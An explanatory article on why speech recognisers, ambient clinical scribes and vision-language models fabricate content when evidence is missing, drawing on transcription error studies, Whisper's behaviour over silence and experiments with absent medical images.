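# Why generative models invent content when evidence is missing, and how clinical review catches it

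## Fabrications, insertions and omissions in clinical transcription

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It has seemed promising for producing clinical notes since the 1980s, but for most of that time doctors had to dictate the notes aloud. A newer kind of product, the ambient scribe, listens to the consultation itself and drafts the note with a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or medical coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

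Speech recognisers and language models can both output fluent, specific text that nothing in the recording supports. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word. The error is awkward in a clinical note because the next doctor usually cannot replay the conversation to check it.

### From the consultation to the signed record

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) describes two forms of dictation. In front-end dictation, the clinician speaks directly into the text fields of the electronic record and corrects the result before saving it. In back-end dictation, the software transcribes a recording, a professional transcriptionist edits the text, and the clinician then reviews and signs it. In both, the clinician composes the note aloud, so every word in the transcript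 should match something in the audio. An ambient scribe instead works from the conversation between patient and clinician, and has to select, reword and arrange what they said to produce a note.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an ambient scribe processes a consultation. A microphone picks up the voices and the noise of the room, and the device converts the sound into numbers. Each later stage works only from the output of the stage before it, so if a patient with chest pain points to where it hurts without naming the place, the later stages have no record of the location. Some products may also process the audio before transcribing it; NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask whether a product reduces background noise or removes extended silences.

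The recogniser then produces a transcript, and further software labels who said what. A wrong label can turn the doctor's question into the patient's statement, or the husband's history into the patient's. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient, and others that included talk about another patient's chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room to discuss them.

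Next, a language model drafts the note from the transcript and formatting instructions, sometimes with extra context from the health record. The model can add unsupported content at this step even if the transcript is perfect. Many notes follow the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), which puts examination findings in the objective section. A template with this section leaves space for findings even if nobody examined the patient.

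The clinician's review comes last. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for checking every note before it enters the record. It also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. GAO adds that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts at all. The evidence that would expose a fabrication can therefore be gone by about the time the note enters the record.

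Some research systems generate notes directly from audio, without a transcript. The BeTraC 2026 challenge, a competition in generating notes from recorded consultations, disallowed transcription as a separate intermediate component, according to *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026). Zhang, Shao and colleagues entered a system of this type, described in *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio* (2026), and found that it outperformed representative two-stage systems. A reviewer would have only the audio to check such a note against.

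Errors can also arise before the software processes the conversation. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), a study of simulated consultations, one commercial scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. When a scribe accurately reports an interpreter's mistake, the note is wrong about the patient even though the software has invented nothing.

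### Encoder and decoder

Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example of how modern ASR produces text because its design is public and many studies of fabricated transcripts use it. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Whisper cuts audio into 30-second segments and converts each one into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, which outputs no words, turns this grid into a series of numbers that represent the sound.

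The decoder produces the words, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the text so far, and the decoder runs again on the longer text. This goes on until the decoder outputs a marker for the end of the transcript. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes a single step as

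$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

where $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ is the text already written, $h$ is the encoder's representation of the sound, and $c$ is a short series of control tokens that specify things like the language and the task.

Only one of the three terms to the right of the bar, $h$, comes directly from the audio. Radford and colleagues accordingly call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". The model's prior is what it has learned from its training data about which text tends to follow which. The evidence is the part of the input that bears on the correct output. Early versions of Whisper often output plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many training transcripts included speakers' names, which 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal. The developers fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker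 labels. They also trained it to output a special marker when a segment contains no speech, but the model predicts this marker as it does any other output, and can get it wrong.

The language model that drafts a note runs through the same loop, with the transcript and the formatting instructions in place of the sound.

### Counting errors in a transcript

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). To calculate it, one lines up the transcript with a reference, meaning a trusted record of what the speaker said, in the way that requires the fewest corrections. Three kinds of mismatch can remain. An insertion is a word in the transcript with no counterpart in the speech, a deletion is a spoken word missing from the transcript, and a substitution is one word in place of another. With $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions, $I$ insertions and $N$ words in the reference,

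$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A doctor might dictate "She takes five milligrams of warfarin every evening", and a recogniser might output "She now takes nine milligrams of warfarin evening".

| Spoken | She | – | takes | five | milligrams | of | warfarin | every | evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | She | now | takes | nine | milligrams | of | warfarin | – | evening |
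| Error | | insertion | | substitution | | | | deletion | |

The doctor spoke eight words and the transcript has three errors, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/8, or 37.5%. The stray "now" counts as much as the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Medical studies therefore judge clinical significance separately. Zhou and colleagues consider an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care.

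WER has no upper limit of 100%, because a recogniser can insert more words than the speaker uttered. It also has no value at all when nobody spoke. If $N$ is zero, the formula divides by zero, and a recogniser that outputs a paragraph over an empty room gets no score. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, therefore count clips instead of words:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{non-speech clips that yield any text}}{\text{all non-speech clips}}$$

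If a recogniser outputs text for 30 out of 1,000 recordings of silence or noise, its fabrication rate on those recordings is 3%. The measure needs no human judgement, since the correct transcript is empty and, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, any text is a fabrication. Developers still have to decide whether punctuation alone counts as text, and *AURA* (2026) reports the rate both with and without punctuation-only outputs. Developers can also use the measure as a pass mark. The requirements in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) include an empty transcript for every clip in a fixed set of silence and noise.

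The clip measure is crude because it counts a clip that yields "so" as much as one that yields an invented prescription. It also cannot find fabrications in the middle of real speech, and WER does not find them reliably either. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 difficult excerpts from company earnings calls and mark the fabricated words in the transcripts from seven recognisers. The WERs of transcripts with and without fabrications overlapped heavily, and fabrications appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error per sixteen spoken words.

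### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is output that states something the input does not support, even if it is true. Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's chest without commenting on it, and the scribe software outputs "lungs clear". The statement may well be true, but nothing in the recording supports it. The doctor can properly add the same words during review because she heard the patient's lungs herself.

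Mishearing is a different failure from fabrication. One of the dictation errors that Zhou and colleagues list is "Verapamil", a heart drug, where the doctor said "Rapamune", a transplant drug. That mistake is dangerous, but the sound of the real word plainly shaped it. Barański and colleagues exclude such errors by telling their annotators to mark only text with no phonetic correspondence to the audio. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, instead define a hallucination by meaning, as a transcript that is fluent and coherent but semantically unrelated to what the speaker said. The two definitions mostly agree, but they can differ on errors like another from dictation, in which the software wrote "neck veins are evaluated" for a doctor's "follow up in 3 to 5 days". This is clearly a hallucination if judged by meaning, but judging it by sound depends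 on how much resemblance a listener hears.

An omission occurs when the note leaves out something that the consultation established. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, give the example of an ear examination recorded without specifying which ear. They suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, because catching one requires remembering the consultation, whereas an addition is visible on the page. An omission can also mislead as a fabrication can. When a doctor dictated allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye, the software kept only the yellow dye. The audio supports that entry, but anyone reading it would conclude that the patient can take furosemide.

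The line between fabrication and reasonable inference is the most contested, and it matters mainly for ambient scribes, because a good note requires some interpretation. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) propose tiers. Turning "pain after every meal" into "postprandial pain" is paraphrase. Writing "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids is inference, which they count as supported. Recording a family history of diabetes for a patient who reported no family history is hallucination.

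The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether reasonable inference counts as an error. The team had an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output against its source, review notes from 100 consultations. When told to flag anything the conversation did not state explicitly, the judge put the mean hallucination rate at 35.2%. When told to accept reasonable inference and given a medical knowledge base to consult, it put the rate at 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The team works for Augnito, a vendor, so it has an interest in the lower number, and similar averages do not establish that the judge and the humans objected to the same statements. Still, it seems right to allow reasonable inference, because a scribe that could only repeat the patient's own words would not be very useful.

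It is less clear how strictly to judge inferences. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, uses a stricter test, counting new clinical information as a hallucination unless the reference text entails it. An ulcer diagnosis would fail this test if the text mentioned only stomach pain and antacids. A trained clinician might well suspect an ulcer on those facts, but the next doctor will read a diagnosis in a signed note as that clinician's own opinion. If she had something else in mind and didn't say so, the note attributes to her an opinion she never held.

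### The definitions applied to four cases

In a hospital dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, a doctor dictated "There is distal biliary obstruction observed", and the software inserted "no" before "distal". That one insertion gives the six-word sentence a word error rate of about 17%, but adds only 0.2 percentage points to the rate for a 500-word note. The transcript now means the opposite of what the doctor found, so it contains a fabrication in the sense of an unsupported statement. It is harder to tell whether the recogniser invented the word. If the doctor hesitated and the software rendered the noise as "no", Barański and colleagues would presumably call it a phonetic error. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) counts any significant change of meaning as a hallucination, whatever the cause. The cause makes no difference to the patient, but it matters a lot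 to an engineer trying to prevent similar errors.

All of the definitions agree on how to classify a whole invented sentence, provided that it resembles nothing the speaker said. However, such a sentence may barely affect the word error rate (WER). Eight invented words in a 500-word dictation add only 1.6 percentage points, and the WER is undefined for a silent recording. The sentence may also look normal. Barański and colleagues tried to pick out fabrications using a language model's measure of how surprising a text is, and it did little better than chance.

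**A physical examination on a telephone call.** *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a call in which the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient could have supplied that description, so the transcript might be perfect and every detail in the section might have a source. The fabrication is the claim that a clinician observed those details. Nobody could reasonably infer from a telephone call that an examination took place. A checker that searches the transcript for each symptom could still pass the whole section.

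In the same audit, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and then said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note read "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues argue that the software treated a withdrawn proposal as the final decision. They do not consider this invention, because the clinician did mention the device, or a simple negation error. Their description of the mechanism is fair, but the entry is still a fabrication by the test of support, because the consultation as a whole gives no grounds for saying that anyone applied a thumb spica.

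## Why learned expectations take over when evidence is weak

When a speech recogniser outputs a sentence that nobody spoke, the words come from what it learned in training. The usual explanation is that the recogniser's prior, its learned expectations about language, determines the output when the recording contains little evidence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains fabricated transcripts this way. The model card for OpenAI's *Whisper* offers a similar hypothesis, that the model mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the sound. This explanation holds up fairly well, but it must also cover training to account for a recogniser that produces text from silence.

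### Prior times likelihood

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine an expectation with evidence. For a candidate text $y$ and a recording $x$,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The prior, $P(y)$, is how probable the text $y$ is before anyone considers the recording $x$. The likelihood, $P(x \mid y)$, is how probable this recording would be if the speaker had said $y$. Multiplying the two for every candidate text, then rescaling the products to sum to one, gives the probability of each text given the recording.

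Suppose a doctor dictates "nine milligrams of warfarin", but "five" is much more common than "nine" in this position in the training text, so the prior gives "five" 95% and "nine" 5%. Only the ratio between the likelihoods matters, so the table sets the likelihood for "five" to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Recording | Likelihood, "five" | Likelihood, "nine" | Result, "five" | Result, "nine" |
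|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 1 | 500 | 4% | 96% |
| Muffled speech | 1 | 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 95% | 5% |

In the clear recording, the sound fits "nine" 500 times better than "five", which outweighs the prior of 19 to 1 for "five". In the muffled recording, the sound still favours "nine", the correct word, but only by a factor of two, so the more common dose, "five", remains more likely. Silence fits both words equally well, so the odds stay at the prior's 19 to 1.

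The table leaves out the correct answer for a silent recording, which is no text. Silence may not help distinguish "five" from "nine", but it is strong evidence that nobody spoke. Suppose the prior gives the empty transcript only 1%, and a silent recording is 1,000 times as probable when nobody speaks as when somebody does. The empty transcript then has a probability of about 91%, so a recogniser that followed Bayes' rule with accurate likelihoods would output no text despite a strong prior in favour of words. If the recogniser has never learned to connect silence with the empty transcript, the factor of 1,000 drops to 1 and the probability stays at 1%. A strong prior therefore explains fabrication over silence only if the recogniser also fails to use silence as evidence.

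### The decoder has no separate prior

Whisper's decoder learns $P(y \mid x)$ directly from pairs of recordings and transcripts, without carrying out this multiplication, and no component of it holds the prior alone. The Bayesian account is an interpretation of what the network does, not a description of its parts.

The interpretation does have some practical backing. Engineers sometimes want to attach a new language model to a finished recogniser, for instance one trained on the vocabulary of a different field. To do this well they need to subtract the expectations that the recogniser already has. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*, describe these expectations as an internal language model that the recogniser picks up implicitly from its training transcripts. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language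 Model Prior Correction* (2021) defines it as the average of the recogniser's output over all possible recordings:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(y) = \sum_x p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Nobody can add up all possible recordings, so engineers approximate, commonly by replacing the encoder's output with zeros and running the decoder. According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), this works because such decoders function much like language models. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) states that the approximation requires the contributions of the sound and the preceding text to roughly add together inside the network.

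Silence is an input like any other. The encoder turns it into a pattern of numbers, and the decoder's response depends on what training paired with that pattern. A silent recording therefore need not have the same effect as the zeros, although *Whisper's Broken Record* (2026), a blog post about Whisper's behaviour over pauses, roughly claims that it does. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* warns that the internal language model becomes unpredictable on speech unlike the training data, so the engineers' estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

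### Why training does not correct the behaviour

A developer trains a recogniser by giving it a recording, checking how much probability it assigned to the correct transcript, and adjusting the network to raise that probability. The loss is the penalty for assigning the correct transcript a low probability. Training reduces the average loss over the training set, but does not directly reduce it for inputs outside that set.

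Speech corpora contain few recordings without speech, because their makers cut long recordings into spoken passages and discard the rest. To look for the effect of this, Zolkepli ran Whisper's large-v3 version on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted obvious failures, such as a long run of one repeated token, or words where a separate voice activity detector found no speech. These failures occurred in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a set of podcasts and YouTube recordings cut to speech, and in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but is not cut this way. AudioSet also has much more background noise, so the cutting cannot explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who tests only on speech corpora could conclude that such failures are rare.

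Developers often train one recogniser on transcripts produced by another, which can pass on the tendency to invent content. They usually filter out the first system's worst transcripts, but Zolkepli points out that this removes the clips that could have taught the new system when to output nothing. According to OpenAI's model card, the company trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed.

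Whisper did encounter silence in training, although *Whisper's Broken Record* says it never did. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech, sampled less often than the others, to teach the model its no-speech marker. They found that the marker's probability alone did not reliably identify these segments, and they had to combine it with the average probability of the output text. Whisper therefore had some training signal on silence, but it was thin and perhaps inconsistent.

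### The formal argument

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical version of the argument for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and output an answer. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the correct answer. The loss of a model with internal settings $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right]$$

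The lowest loss that any model can reach is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. The cost of ignoring the image is the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

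Here $\theta^*$ is the best model overall and $\theta_{\text{text}}$ is the best model that ignores the image. The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Ignoring the image can add very little to a model's training loss. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, it adds an average of one bit per question if the answer is "yes" half the time, 0.47 bits if the answer is "yes" 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99%. Training on questions with such lopsided answers therefore does little to make a model use the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that developers usually build these models on top of a language model that already predicts text very well, which tilts training further towards answers from text.

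Their other proposition concerns missing images. If every training question comes with a suitable image, then the model's behaviour without one, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \varnothing)$, does not appear anywhere in the loss. The model could decline to answer or describe an imaginary tumour, and the loss would be identical. To predict which of these happens, Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages over the images that usually go with such a question:

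$$\text{answer without an image} \approx \sum_v w_q(v) \times \text{answer given image } v$$

where the weight $w_q(v)$ reflects how often images like $v$ accompany question $q$ in the training data. If one kind of image is much likelier than the rest, it dominates the sum, and the output reads as though that image were in front of the model. Since people tend to save and share images that show something noteworthy, the imagined image will tend to show something noteworthy too.

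It is true almost by definition that the loss places no constraint on missing images. The averaging, however, is an assumption, because the proof does not show that a network given inputs outside its training set must behave as if it had filled in the most likely image.

Ahmed and colleagues also gave ten open models questions paired with a black image, an unrelated image from the same field, or an image from another field. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. An LLM judge scored the answers, and a comparison with human labels indicated that it overcounted these cases. The team then trained one of the models further, using only questions with suitable images, and its rate on a development set rose from 45% to 96%. Training that never includes a missing or wrong image can evidently make the problem worse.

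However, the theory may explain only part of that jump. Instructing the same model to answer directly, without the extra training, raised its fabrication rate to 90%. The training may have worked largely by teaching the model to give short, direct answers, which leave little room to mention that the picture is black. Better evidence for the theory is that adding black images to the training, with a refusal as the correct answer, eliminated fabrication on black images but left it at 92% on wrong images.

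The argument that a model can ignore its input with little increase in loss applies poorly to speech recognition. Nobody can guess a transcript from the instruction "transcribe this", so a recogniser that ignored the sound would have an enormous loss. The argument applies better to single words, because after "five milligrams of warfarin every" the sound adds little to what the text already suggests. The argument about missing input applies well to speech if missing images are replaced with recordings that contain no speech.

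Note drafting partly resembles both cases. A template heading such as "Physical examination" works like a question that usually has an answer, because findings follow it in most notes. The examination invented for the telephone call that Fox and colleagues describe is what one would expect from a model that had seen few notes with that heading left blank. This is an analogy, since vendors do not generally publish the training data needed to test it.

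### Why silence turns into sign-offs

When a recogniser writes something over silence, it often writes one of the same few phrases. Zolkepli's collection of recurring fabricated phrases includes "thank you for watching", its Malay equivalent and a Russian phrase meaning "to be continued". These phrases belong to the ends of videos and television episodes.

*Whisper's Broken Record* suggests that the connection comes from captioned videos, which often close with music or a silent title card while the caption file still contains a thank-you to viewers or a credit for the subtitles. Radford and colleagues paired each 30-second segment of training audio with whatever transcript text fell within that period. If a sign-off caption appeared over silence, the model was trained to produce that sign-off from silence. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because OpenAI has not released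 the training data. But it fits the many incomplete and misaligned transcripts that Radford and colleagues found when they inspected sources with high error rates. They removed the worst sources, but some bad pairs very likely remained. The explanation also fits the invented speaker names that early versions of Whisper learned from transcripts.

On this account, the model was trained incorrectly on silence as well as too little. In Bayesian terms, silence in such data is evidence for "thanks for watching". A model that outputs the phrase over a silent clip is making a reasonable prediction of what a caption file would contain, but the user wanted to know what somebody said.

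A near tie at the first word can end in a fluent, confident sentence, because the decoder bases each word's probability on the text so far. In an invented example, the decoder processes a silent clip and gives 40% to "Thanks" and 30% to ending the transcript at once. Software that always takes the most probable token picks "Thanks". After that, "for" has a probability of 70%, and "watching" then has 90%. The probability of stopping after "Thanks for" is close to zero because captions hardly ever stop there. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "Thanks for watching" has a probability of about 25% ($0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9$), which is lower than the 30% for the empty transcript. The software misses the more probable transcript because it chooses one token at a time.

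The same thing happens across longer recordings. Whisper can receive the transcript of the previous 30 seconds as context for the next 30. Radford and colleagues trained it this way in the hope that earlier text would help to resolve ambiguous audio, and on average it helps slightly. In their tests on seven sets of long recordings, the mean word error rate (WER) fell from 10.2% to 10.0%, though it rose from 4.6% to 6.2% on one set. When the next 30 seconds contain no speech, the earlier text may be the strongest influence on the output. If the decoder repeats the last sentence, the repetition becomes context for the next segment and makes another repetition more likely. Radford and colleagues list these repeat loops among Whisper's remaining errors, along with transcripts unrelated to the audio.

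### Questions about images that nobody attached

Missing images are a cleaner test of learned expectations than silent recordings, because a silent recording is still an input. When an image is entirely absent, the question is the only evidence the model has.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the leading commercial models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories from medicine to street scenes, and sent them without any image. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They called a response a mirage if it described the non-existent image with no sign of doubt. GPT-5 judged each response by checking whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty.

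Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. When the team added an instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Such an instruction normally accompanies a real image, so it makes an image seem likelier, even though it also draws attention to the missing evidence. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates.

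The invented details were specific. GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report on a chest X-ray and concluded that it was normal. Gemini 3 Pro reported an acute stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer. The models would probably disagree in this way if each supplied its own most likely image.

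To see which diagnoses came up, Asadi and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, again with no image. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases as a group outnumbered both. They included conditions that need urgent action, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack called STEMI. This matches the prediction that a model will imagine a noteworthy image. However, the prompt in this part of the study included a statement that it had one attachment, so the results are better evidence of which diseases a model invents when led to expect an image than of how often it would invent them without that statement.

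#### Scores without images

In the other half of the study, four models took six benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to this. The following figures are calculated from the counts that Asadi and colleagues give for three of the benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (clinical medicine) and MMMU-Pro (a range of academic subjects).

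| Benchmark | Score from pure chance | GPT-5.1, without → with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with | Gemini 3 Pro, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 20% | 44% → 62% | 45% → 64% | 32% → 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 44% → 66% | 49% → 66% | 38% → 78% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 48% → 76% | 50% → 68% | 45% → 81% |

All of the scores without images are well above chance, so the question text gives away a lot about the answers, and a model loses little accuracy by ignoring the image. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought, but for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, images added slightly more than the text alone achieved. The comparison also doesn't account for guessing. Random guessing would score about 50% on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, which leaves at most 50 points for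 images to add.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Without access to the X-rays, it relied on patterns learned from the benchmark, such as which kinds of answer tend to be correct. It could also write plausible explanations of what the X-ray showed.

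Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks above. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is lower than random guessing would achieve. The method itself causes part of that fall, because it keeps only questions that the model had already answered incorrectly without the image. The cleaned benchmark may be useful for ranking models, as the team intends, but the drop does not measure how much of the original score was fake.

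#### Guessing against assuming

One result does not fully fit the idea that a model simply relies on its prior when evidence is missing. GPT-5.1 answered the same questions without images under two prompts. One did not mention that the image was missing, and the other said it had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a guess. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, accuracy was higher in 23 and lower in five when the prompt did not mention the missing image.

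If the model drew on the same prior in both conditions, the scores should have been about equal. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but describes an image when left to assume there is one. The description would then draw on associations from its training with real images, including hidden regularities of the benchmarks. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

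The result may have a simpler explanation. The guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reason for the answer, so the two conditions differed in more than the mention of a missing image. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from outputs and did not observe it. It seems safer to conclude that asking a model to guess is not a good way to find out what it will do when an image silently fails to load.

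### Diagnoses that follow the patient's description

A prior does not have to be fixed. If there is no image but the prompt describes the patient, the description is evidence of a sort, and it should shift which diagnosis the model invents. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this at Carnegie Mellon University with newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (All three developers have released further models since.)

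Each prompt asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan or photograph of a mole and indicated one attachment, but included no image. Most began with a line such as "I am a 65-year-old white man". Vohra varied age, sex and race to make 12 descriptions, added a version with no description, and ran every combination 100 times on each model, for a total of 11,700 requests. Models had to fill in a form with fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present, but they could leave the diagnosis blank.

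*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's summary, reports that the models refused about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. These rates varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image, in about half of its responses, and by Vohra's figures it accounts for nearly nine-tenths of all the invented diagnoses. Claude invented diagnoses for six combinations, and Gemini almost never did.

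The patient descriptions had a large effect on the diagnoses. Claude always refused to diagnose the mole without a description, but it answered melanoma 94 times out of 100 when the patient was described as a 65-year-old white man. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of its responses about chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients of either sex. In one answer, Claude wrote its grounds in the diagnosis field: "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern".

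Melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans. Vohra argues that the data cannot distinguish a biased model from one that has learned true differences in prevalence. That seems right about the direction of the shifts, but the diagnoses themselves are harder to justify by prevalence. Sapio cites a cancer centre's estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma, so a model that relied on prevalence would call nearly every unseen mole harmless, whoever the patient was. The answers make more sense if the model's prior reflects medical images and case reports, in which a mole on an older white man may well have been included because it was a melanoma. Such a prior would be a poor guide to patients in a clinic even if it matched the training data perfectly.

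Vohra also found a failure that the MIRAGE scoring could miss. In 62 of Claude's 94 invented melanoma diagnoses, the reasoning included an acknowledgment that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. A judge that checks for any admission of a missing image, like the one in the MIRAGE study, would count these responses as honest. A hospital system that reads only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma. Checking the field for whether an image was present would not help, because Claude marked an image as present in all 100 responses.

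### One failure or two

Asadi and colleagues treat mirages as a single phenomenon, but Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that there are two kinds. In textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question without representing an image. With a spurious image, the model builds an internal representation of an image it was not given and answers from that. The difference could matter for repairs because removing training questions whose wording gives away the answer might fix textual bias but would probably not stop a model from constructing spurious images.

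To look for the two failures, the researchers examined the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, while the models answered questions with the image present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response without the image, and not mirage-like if the model responded without the image that it could not answer. They then reworded questions slightly until the same question and image produced both kinds of response. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity.

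The probes worked best on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, where they were 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance. Their accuracy on the other two benchmarks ranged from 57% to 68%. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses reached about 60% on VQA-RAD, so the internal activity held some information beyond the wording. A version of the probe that used the difference in activity with and without the image reached 96% or more, but this is less impressive because the labels themselves came from comparing responses with and without the image.

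To connect these accuracies to two separate failures, Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the question text helps a model to find the right answer $a^*$:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the text helped. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text alone slightly hurt, and mirages there were more common on the questions whose text helped least. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that VQA-RAD mirages mostly involve spurious images, since the text provides so little information. They also infer that the other benchmarks mix both failures, which makes the probes less reliable.

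This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If mixing were the problem, sorting the questions by whether a person would need the image should have made the probes more accurate, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that a model may need the image for different things than a person does. That is fair, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They describe their account as a correlational hypothesis and call for experiments that alter the internal activity to see what changes. Whether the account is right may not matter much for the formal argument, because ordinary training would penalise neither failure.

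### What the account leaves open

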